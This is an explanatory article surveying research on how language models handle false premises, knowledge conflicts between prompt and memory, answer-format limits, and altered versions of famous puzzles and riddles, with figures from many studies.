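As a made-up example, a method that simply answers might score 2 on false premises and 4.9 on true ones, for a weighted total of 4.5. A method that often challenges premises might score 4.5 and 3.5, for a total of only 3.6. Simply answering also scored best in the experiments, although it rarely caught a false premise. The weighting treats needlessly correcting a true premise as being as bad as endorsing a false one, which seems doubtful for questions about cancer.

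### One-word and answer-only replies

The instruction "Answer in one word" makes the first word the whole reply, so the model has no room to work anything out or correct a mistake, and hardly any to ask what the user means. The format also hides which reading the model chose. When asked whether an American flag would have enough stars to cut out for an art project, GPT-4 said "No" for 12 stars, "Yes" for 13 and "No" for 14. Today's flag has 50, so a person would say yes each time. The original flag had 13, which suggests that GPT-4 was looking for a flag with exactly the right number, though its one-word answers can't confirm this.

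In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits reduce performance. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the reasoning mode off or at its minimum. They then added an instruction to give the final answer directly without any reasoning. In a separate test on four of the models, they started the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and let the model continue.

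| Type of answer | Accuracy change, strict instruction (points) | Replies with visible reasoning, before and after the instruction (%) | Accuracy change, pre-written opening (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Almost none | 5.2 → 0.1 | −9 |
| Multiple choice | Small | 45.6 → 5.4 | −18 |
| Open-ended | About −15 | 99.7 → 62.0 | −51 |

The 15-point loss is an average over the five models that could switch reasoning off completely, and it applies only to the open-ended questions, which were all mathematics problems. Many models still wrote out their reasoning despite the instruction, and only about 40% of their open-ended replies contained just the answer.

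The pre-written opening shows the harm of early commitment most directly. With it, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. The grading counted only the first boxed answer, so the result ignores any later corrections by the model.

The yes-or-no questions came from different tests and weren't mathematics problems, so the table mixes the effects of answer type and subject. To separate them, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same mathematics questions in all three forms for Qwen3-32B. Accuracy was 78.9% when the model had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, 77.8% with multiple choice and 52.6% with neither format. The type of answer therefore affects accuracy even when the questions are the same, though guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right and far fewer of the others.

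The one-word limit does the most harm when an answer requires calculation. The December questions require almost none, which fits with GPT-4 answering "Yes" about mammoths even when it had room to explain.

### What reasoning before the reply changes

A reasoning model can work through a question in a hidden passage before choosing its first visible word. This largely removes the problem with primes and flights, where the model had to commit to an answer before it could calculate one. Reasoning training also seems to make models better at recovering from errors. In Jia and Mu's experiment, a small DeepSeek model trained this way was less likely to follow a planted mistake.

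But the model also writes its hidden reasoning one token at a time, and the user's premise is in the context before that reasoning starts. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points. They read 240 replies in which reasoning models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and in 82% of those, a small error in gathering evidence led to a confident wrong conclusion. Models also gave fewer neutral answers with reasoning on.

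Evidence on whether more reasoning helps with false premises is mixed. GPT-OSS 20B explained 54.8% of the invented terms in PhantomBench with low reasoning and 41.0% with medium. On BullshitBench, more reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered the scores of several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. Reasoning can also make a model accept fewer true premises. When Gemini 3 Flash reasoned before checking the premises about cancer, it accepted 25 of the 116 true ones, down from 38.

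Some experimental models, called diffusion models, draft a whole stretch of text and revise it over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so later reasoning can change an earlier answer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes such a model responding to an instruction to give its answer before its reasoning. On the fourth pass, the model's leading answer was 9, which was wrong, but over the next three passes it finished the calculation and changed the answer to 8. In other cases, the model settled on an answer before the reasoning was complete and then had difficulty changing it.

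## When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

An invented term leaves a model with nothing to remember. If a prompt instead denies a fact the model knows, two answers compete, and researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, devised what has become the standard test, the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Warsaw is the memorised answer and London the in-context answer, so

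$$P(\text{memorised}) = P(\text{Warsaw} \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad P(\text{in-context}) = P(\text{London} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The two probabilities needn't add up to one, because the model may name a third city or none. The log-odds of the in-context answer against the memorised one are positive when the model favours London. Most published figures are instead the share of prompts on which the model favours a given answer. To find which answer it favours, experimenters either let the model write a few tokens and see which city it names, or check which of the two names has the higher probability.

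A prompt that says London is the capital of Poland is also ambiguous. The writer may be mistaken, or may be setting up a story or an exercise in which it is true. If a fact changed after the model was trained, the prompt may be more up to date than the model. The test therefore measures which answer a model uses, and the better answer depends on the situation.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

A count of answers misses a sentence that moves the probability of London from 1% to 40%, since Warsaw still wins. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that use the whole distribution of answers. The persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ is

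$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $a$, and $p(a \mid q)$ is an answer's probability averaged over contexts. The score is zero if the context leaves the distribution at that average, and it grows as the distribution moves away. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

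$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q)$$

This is zero if the answers don't depend on the context at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in ten contains the sentence about London and the other nine contain something irrelevant. The model gives London 0.7 and Warsaw 0.3 after the London sentence, and London 0.1 and Warsaw 0.9 otherwise. Averaged over all ten prompts, London gets 0.16 and Warsaw 0.84. The London sentence then has a persuasion score of

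$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.16} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.84} \approx 0.72$$

while an irrelevant sentence scores about 0.015. The question's susceptibility is $0.1 \times 0.72 + 0.9 \times 0.015$, or about 0.09.

Du and colleagues computed the scores for six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public, on 122 kinds of question. Contexts that mentioned the person or place in the question were nearly always more persuasive than those that didn't. Adding "Definitely" made a context more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but not for open ones. For 73 of the 122 open questions, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible to context about real entities than about invented ones. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for entities that appeared more often with their answers in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

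The scores use only next-token probabilities, so two answers that begin the same way are hard to tell apart. The scores also depend on which contexts the experimenter includes.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that the persuasion score measures the size of a shift but not its direction. A sentence that made the model more confident in Warsaw could score as high as one that changed its answer to London. The paper's targeted persuasion score adds a target answer. In its simplest form, it is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it, so if the context raises London's probability from 0.1 to 0.7, the score is 0.6.

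Nguyen and colleagues also applied their score to words with several meanings. When asked to choose among four meanings of "run", the model gave moving fast a probability of 93%. Sentences that implied another meaning, such as one about running a company, shifted much of that probability. Across 100 words with four meanings each, such sentences moved the model significantly towards the intended meaning in 92.25% of cases. The same score can therefore measure both knowledge conflicts and ambiguous words, because in both the context has to overcome a prior.

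### Size and familiarity

The 2023 experiment paired 248 countries with each other's capitals, which made nearly 63,000 prompts, and tested Pythia and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Models of all sizes also gave it more often when the country was common in training text. They were less likely to repeat the false capital from the prompt if that city was common too. For example, they repeated Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing.

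In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*) repeated the test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families and added five other kinds of fact. The table gives the average share of memorised answers, that share's rank correlation with model size, and the change in the share from pretrained to post-trained versions.

| Kind of fact | Memorised answers (%) | Correlation with size | Qwen3 post-training (points) | Ministral Instruct (points) | Ministral Reasoning (points) |
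|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 30 | +0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 22 | +0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Author of a book | 18 | +0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | 7 | +0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founder | 7 | +0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official language | 58 | +0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All | 24 | +0.53 | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

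Larger models do give the memorised answer more often when the prompt contradicts it, but partly because they have memorised more. When the prompt contained no false sentence, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly, so they had no correct memorised answer to give when it did. Models from 1.4 billion parameters upwards correctly named at least 85% of the capitals and official languages, so these two rows come closest to testing whether a model follows memory or context. They also show the weakest correlations with size. The pattern varies within model families too. For company headquarters, larger Pythia models gave fewer memorised answers.

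Fouilhé and colleagues sorted countries into ten groups by how often their names occur in a collection of web text, news and Wikipedia. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital for 10.9% of prompts about the rarest group and 74.5% of those about the most common. The trend was clear enough to support the 2023 finding in 17 of the 31 models.

The best-known exceptions are Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, where the effect disappears. The 14B result is weak evidence because the model gave the memorised capital at most 2.4% of the time in any group, which left almost no room for a trend. The pretrained version of the same model is a better counterexample, since it gave the memorised capital 25.3% of the time for the rarest countries and 24.0% for the most common. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly. Qwen3's developers report 36 trillion tokens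 of training text, 120 times as many as for Pythia. Alternatively, the collection used to count names may not match Qwen's training text, which isn't public.

### What post-training does to the balance

On average, post-training made Qwen3 rely less on memory, Ministral's Instruct version rely more on it, and Ministral's Reasoning version rely slightly less. These averages hide large reversals. On questions about book authors, the share of memorised answers fell by 59.8 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral Instruct model of the same size.

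These figures may not carry over to ordinary chats. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same text without a chat template, so that the format wouldn't differ between versions. The post-trained models therefore didn't receive prompts in the format they had learned. The researchers also limited replies to ten tokens, which is too few for a reasoning model to reason.

Other recent comparisons mostly find that post-training shifts models towards memory. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three small models before and after post-training. When the prompt stated the false fact in one short sentence, the share of answers that followed the prompt fell from 67.5% to 26.3% for Llama 3.2, from 64.5% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5, and from 87.0% to 36.9% for Gemma 3. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, found that post-trained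 models accepted false statements less often than pretrained ones, averaged over 18 models. Context still affects post-trained models, though. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), added context lowered the performance of three pretrained models on one dataset by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, and that of their post-trained versions by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%.

Training a model to follow instructions can make it disregard what the user has written, possibly because of the examples used in the training. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) argues that the usual examples pair a request with a response without supplying the relevant knowledge, and so encourage the model to answer from memory. According to *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), even examples that include a document may teach this habit, because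 a model that learned the answer in pretraining can produce the right response without using the document.

Neither account explains why Qwen3 moved the other way when Qwen2.5, an earlier generation from the same company, moved towards memory. The cause could be different training examples or the different prompts in the two experiments.

Pandere and colleagues also found that the post-trained models still usually gave the in-context answer when several coherent sentences supported the false fact, for example by adding that the footballer Lionel Messi had been drafted into the NBA. The post-trained models did so 87.8% to 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.3% to 100% for the pretrained models. Post-training had mainly taught these models to resist contradictions that lacked such support.

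### Supporting, irrelevant and repeated text

In all 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, a coherent passage raised the share of in-context answers, by 1 to 57 percentage points with a median of 19. This effect is at least understandable, since a person might also trust a detailed account more than a single odd sentence.

When Fouilhé and colleagues put a 128-token paragraph about plant cells between a false sentence (London is the capital of Poland) and the question, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that matched the false sentence rose from 29% to 93%. The paragraph named no countries or capitals. When it came before the false sentence instead, the share was about 41%. It is hard to explain why the unrelated paragraph had this effect. A simple preference for recent text would produce the opposite result, because the false sentence was right next to the question when the paragraph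 came first.

The same paragraph raised in-context answers by 22.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral Reasoning model, but lowered them by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 in the smallest pretrained Ministral model. In the latter two models, the extra text seems to have weakened the effect of the false sentence.

Other additions had more predictable effects, at least in Pythia. True statements about other countries' capitals generally made in-context answers less frequent. Repeating the false sentence once raised their share to between 85% and 97% at every model size. When the sentence said that the capital was *not* London, the largest Pythia model preferred London in 9% of cases, down from 51%. The smallest preferred it in 97%, about as often as before. The presence of the name evidently affected that model's answers more than what the sentence claimed.

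### The phrasing of the claim and the question

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how much the question itself mattered by keeping the false sentence and replacing the question with the opening of a statement, such as "I learned that the capital of Poland is". The difference was largest in the post-trained Qwen3-14B without any filler, which gave the memorised answer 0.0% of the time in the question-and-answer format but 95.0% of the time after "Of course, the capital of Poland is". (The paper's abstract gives the difference as 80 points, which corresponds to its tests on Pythia.) The differences for GPT-2 were only 7 to 16 points, so sensitivity to phrasing is not limited to old models.

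This may be because people write "Of course" before well-known facts, so the phrase makes Warsaw a more likely continuation. The paper does not establish which features of the wording cause the changes.

The phrasing of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In their 2026 benchmark, Du and colleagues put 3,462 false facts into 19 forms, from plain assertion to poetry and sarcasm. To count as persuaded, a model had to reject the true answer and accept the false one in two separate yes-or-no questions. Appeals to an authority and instructions such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive forms, and claims like "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least.

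Some of these differences are sensible, since a brother's belief is poor evidence and a sentence that only reports it doesn't claim it is true. But the models were also unusually willing to accept claims phrased as if to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), even though that phrasing adds no evidence.

### When the model has already answered

Newer commercial models can be far more likely than the small open ones to follow a prompt that contradicts what they learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a sentence that named the wrong person or thing. The tests, published in May 2026, used a temperature of 0 and no system prompt.

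In the first set-up, the model saw the false sentence and then the question. In the second, the model first answered the question, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, as a percentage. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of the subjects by Wikipedia page views.

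| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, all | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

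Claude adopted nearly every false answer when it saw only the sentence, but 14 percentage points fewer after it had given its own answer. Fame made little difference when Claude saw only the sentence, but a large difference once it had answered. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model's memory competes with the prompt mainly when something has activated that memory. Telling the model in a single message what it had said earlier was less effective, and Claude still adopted 94.2% of the false answers and GPT-5.5 adopted 98.2%.

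The comparison is imperfect because only the two-turn version included a warning that a new source disagreed. That warning might make a model more careful even if it hadn't already given an answer. The earlier answer probably matters too, since models tend not to correct errors in their own replies, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

When told to rely only on the document, all five models gave its false answer every time, apart from replies that matched neither the false answer nor the correct one. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost never gave the false answer when told to use their own knowledge instead. Llama and DeepSeek followed that second instruction much less reliably.

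The percentages in the last column exclude replies that matched neither answer. The paper's breakdown by fame implies that about a third of Claude's replies and half of Gemini's matched neither. Claude adopted the false answer in 5 of the 100 cases and Gemini in 6, so the reversal is real, but the models recovered their original answers less often than the table suggests.

This is partly because the models often answered incorrectly even without a false sentence, getting only 40% to 62% of the questions right. For many questions, the model's own answer was therefore a guess, and dropping it did little harm. In the single-message version, Llama gave the false answer to 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. But some of the false answers were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and these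 would be easier to reject.

### The older figures of 47% and 96%

Jeripity Venkata uses the same scheme to reconcile two well-known results that seem to conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues had a language model write fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and models followed these passages about 96% of the time.

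The paper reports a gap of 49 points, but one figure counts answers kept and the other counts answers changed. If 47% of answers were kept, at most 53% can have followed the passage, so the gap is at least 43 points. On Jeripity Venkata's account, both experiments use the first set-up, with a single document and no earlier answer, but differ in the quality of the document. A passage about Warsaw with the name changed to London still contains details that fit Warsaw, unlike one written about London from the start.

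That explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiments don't test it, because they used only single assertive sentences. Fouilhé and colleagues and Pandere and colleagues give it better support, since they compared short and coherent versions of the same false facts. But coherence can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 99.1% of sentences that had no supporting detail. The two older experiments also used models from different generations, and newer chat models may treat text from the user as material they should use.

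### Memory heads and context heads

Several experiments have looked for the competition inside the network. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Pythia-1.4B has 384 of them. Yu and colleagues calculated how much each head's output raised the score of the memorised city relative to the in-context one. They found that some heads, which they called memory heads, consistently favoured the memorised city, while others favoured the in-context one.

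They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7. Across all the prompts, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%. The head seemed to deal with geography rather than memory in general, because it promoted place names and related words, and the adjustment failed on a dataset with other kinds of facts.

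*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) locates memory and context heads in the later layers and attributes the conflict to the point where their outputs merge. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can change with the prompt. They switched off heads in a small Gemma model one at a time, first with the false capital in a single sentence and then with a coherent passage. Of the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the in-context answer after the sentence, two had the opposite effect after the passage. Removing one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the passage.

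The effects of adjusting several components don't simply add up either. With a coherent false passage in the prompt, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03 before any adjustment. Adjusting the single most helpful component raised it to 0.12, and adjusting the top three raised it to 0.24, but adjusting the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Later components depend on the output of earlier ones, so an adjustment that works alone may interfere with another.

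Post-training seems to change how strongly these heads act more than which heads matter. Pandere and colleagues listed the most influential heads in each pretrained network and its post-trained version, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was between 0.60 and 0.82, and only two or three heads per family changed roles. To check that the heads affected the answer, the researchers suppressed the top five context heads, which reduced in-context answers by 31 to 83 points in the pretrained networks. Suppressing random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing.

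This doesn't contradict the role changes that Li and colleagues found, because one comparison changes only the training and the other changes only the prompt.

The memorised and in-context answers separate late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the network had stopped there. In every family, the gap between the two answers became decisive only in the second half of the layers. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, trained simple classifiers to predict from Llama 3's internal state which kind of answer it would give, and these were also most accurate in the later layers. Both methods show where the preference becomes readable, but earlier layers may already have computed much of it in a form that the methods don't detect.

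If models have a general internal signal for trusting memory over the prompt, a classifier trained to detect it on one kind of task should work on another. Bae and colleagues trained classifiers on factual questions and tested them on programming tasks. Accuracy was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing, though it reached 80.65% in a few layers of the largest model. A general signal may exist in part, but most of what the classifiers learned was specific to the task.

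### Does a model have one balance between memory and context?

How much a model relies on its memory over the prompt depends on how the question is worded. Qwen3-14B relies entirely on the context with one wording and almost entirely on memory with another, so no single number can describe its reliance on memory across all wordings.

A more careful version would give each model a fixed lean toward memory or context, measured in log-odds, and let the facts and the wording add to it or subtract from it. Famous facts would then be harder to override, and "Of course" would favour memory, without any change in the lean. This requires a given change in the prompt to push the same model in the same direction whatever else the prompt contains, which doesn't always happen. In Pythia, the wording "Poland's capital is" strongly discouraged in-context answers when it directly followed the false sentence,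 but encouraged them when 128 tokens of unrelated text separated the two.

The effect of size can also reverse between tasks. In Bae and colleagues' tests, larger Llama 3 models relied more on memory for factual questions. But when the prompt said that a Python function was deprecated (no longer recommended for use), the two larger models were more likely than the smallest to avoid it, although all three usually used it anyway. Results also differed among factual questions: the models mostly kept their memorised capitals but repeated the prompt's false winners of Olympic events. Similarly, a date in the system prompt could change the year a model stated but leave the year its answers implied almost unchanged.

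How changeable a fact is may also matter. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models resisted new information more for facts that change over time or are in dispute than for facts that never change. This is a problem because facts that change, such as who is president, are the ones that need updating. Changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and he counted edits to the whole entry instead of to the fact in question.

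Models differ on average under identical conditions, so comparing them can still be useful if the prompt, format and set of facts are stated. But the results may not predict how models behave with ordinary documents. Augenstein reports that outright conflicts are rare in text retrieved from real sources, and that models reject what they are given less often than artificial tests suggest. These tests also don't cover prompts that never state the contradiction openly, such as a famous riddle with one detail changed.

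## When a changed puzzle gets the famous answer

A famous riddle with one detail changed contradicts what a model has learned, but less obviously than a sentence that calls London the capital of Poland, because nothing marks the change and almost every other word still suggests the original answer.

Research on this effect began with ciphers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model's accuracy would depend on how common the task is in internet text, how probable the correct output is as text, and how probable the input is. They expected this even for tasks with a single right answer and a fixed method of finding it, where probability should not matter.

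One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

The size of the shift mattered too. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but it appears less than a hundredth as often in web text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6 rather than 490.2.

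### Why the likely text wins

The published version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, explains the prediction with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

With a known shift, only one sentence can produce a given string of letters, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence and the second should not matter. But a network's estimate of the first factor is never perfect. Wrong sentences keep some probability, and the second factor then makes whichever sentence is more common as text more likely to be chosen.

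In one test, the right answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letters favour "chanted" by 20 to 1, but that "changed" is 200 times as probable in this sentence. The odds on "changed" are then

$$\frac{200}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = 10$$

and the wrong word has a probability of 91%, although the model has read the letters fairly well.

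With a rare shift, the model gets so little from the letters that its answer depends almost entirely on the prior. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Of the 25 possible shifts, it scored at least 50% on the three most common and under 3% on each of the others.

The probability of the input usually mattered much less, but it had a large effect when models had to give the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name.

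McCoy and colleagues asked for answers directly, without step-by-step reasoning, and claimed only that some cases are harder than others. McCoy, Yao and colleagues later repeated several of the tasks on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters.

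The probability of the output still made a large difference. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

### Famous puzzles made easy

An altered puzzle is a hard test for a chat model because its wording closely matches a text the model has probably seen many times with the same answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed each just enough to make the answer obvious.

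In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For only one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three, so the answer is no.

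The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off, which leaves only maroon. The reasoning model o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the argument from the original puzzle. It showed that the rule about multiples of three no longer excluded an all-maroon island and concluded that one must be possible, without mentioning the pairs.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3 and from 75.3% to 19.6% for GPT-4o. Human annotators also found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. About a fifth of each model's solutions were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

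To check whether the easy versions were badly worded or harder than they looked, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever supporters of two different teams meet. All nine models did better on the rewritten puzzles, and their average accuracy rose from about 52% to 62%. The familiar wording was therefore part of the problem, though a small part for o3, whose accuracy rose from 75% to 80%, a difference of about three puzzles.

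Newer models have also failed altered probability problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant has a better chance of winning by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended it.

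### Riddles without the trick

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 such pairs. The cowboy in its list arrives on a Sunday and stays one night. Nine models, all with extended reasoning off, answered each riddle ten times in separate conversations at a temperature of 1, for a total of 5,400 replies. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation.

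The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. One hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three riddles of each kind. They did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model looked for wordplay or some other trick when the question needed none. Any alternative answer that made sense counted as correct, including a reply that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and that he left on a Monday. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, and its grades closely matched those of a person who scored 240 of them.

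The people had no time limit, though, while the models had to answer almost at once, and the prompt's wording encouraged them to give the answer before the explanation. As with the questions about prime numbers, a model that has already written the famous answer may then just write an explanation that supports it. The 34-point drop was measured on quick replies, so it doesn't show how the same models would do with time to reason.

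### Does the model remember the riddle?

A model could fail here because it recalls the answer to one particular riddle, or because it has learned more generally that questions of this form contain a trick. To measure recall of specific riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each original riddle and told it to continue word for word. A shorter opening often fits several riddles, and a longer one leaves little to complete except a stock question such as "How is that possible?"

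The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest almost exactly, next to its accuracy. All figures are percentages. (The accuracy figures are raw scores. The paper also gives statistical estimates, which are 98.8% and 30.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.)

| Model | Originals recited almost exactly | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
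| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the originals, but this may be because better models do both. Fascendini and colleagues therefore compared recall riddle by riddle, adjusting for each model's general ability and each riddle's difficulty. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

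If a model had a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, that much extra recall would lower the chance to about 43%. If it had an 85% chance of solving the original, the same extra recall would raise the chance to about 89%. General ability can't easily explain why the same recall helps with the original riddle and hurts with the altered one.

However, the effect is too small to explain the whole drop. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost exactly, though it closely paraphrased many, and it got about half of the altered ones wrong. A general tendency to look for a trick probably explains much of the rest.

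A model can also remember a riddle without giving its answer to an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved nearly as many originals, but it answered 86.0% of the altered ones correctly, compared with 34.6% for Claude. Gemini used a trick on an estimated 3.4% of the altered riddles, compared with 77.8% for Claude. The experiment doesn't show why the models differ, though training could be the reason.

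### Kinds of error and attempts to prevent them

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with different answers from the originals. The eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and five small open models ranged from 22.1% to 49.7%.

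Models often repeated the standard solution. In one variant of the three-jugs puzzle, a man needs exactly four litres of water and one of his jugs already contains four. The correct number of pours is zero, but a model answered one. Other solutions were far longer than the puzzle required. Qwen's wrong solutions averaged 51 steps, compared with 5 to 9 for the other small models.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the steps in 50 solutions by the small models to see where the reasoning went wrong. Roughly half of the steps were sound. Among the faulty starting points, about a quarter were true but didn't support the conclusion, slightly fewer were assumptions not stated in the puzzle, and about a fifth misstated the puzzle's facts. These shares are rough because GPT-4o's classifications matched human annotators' only 71% of the time.

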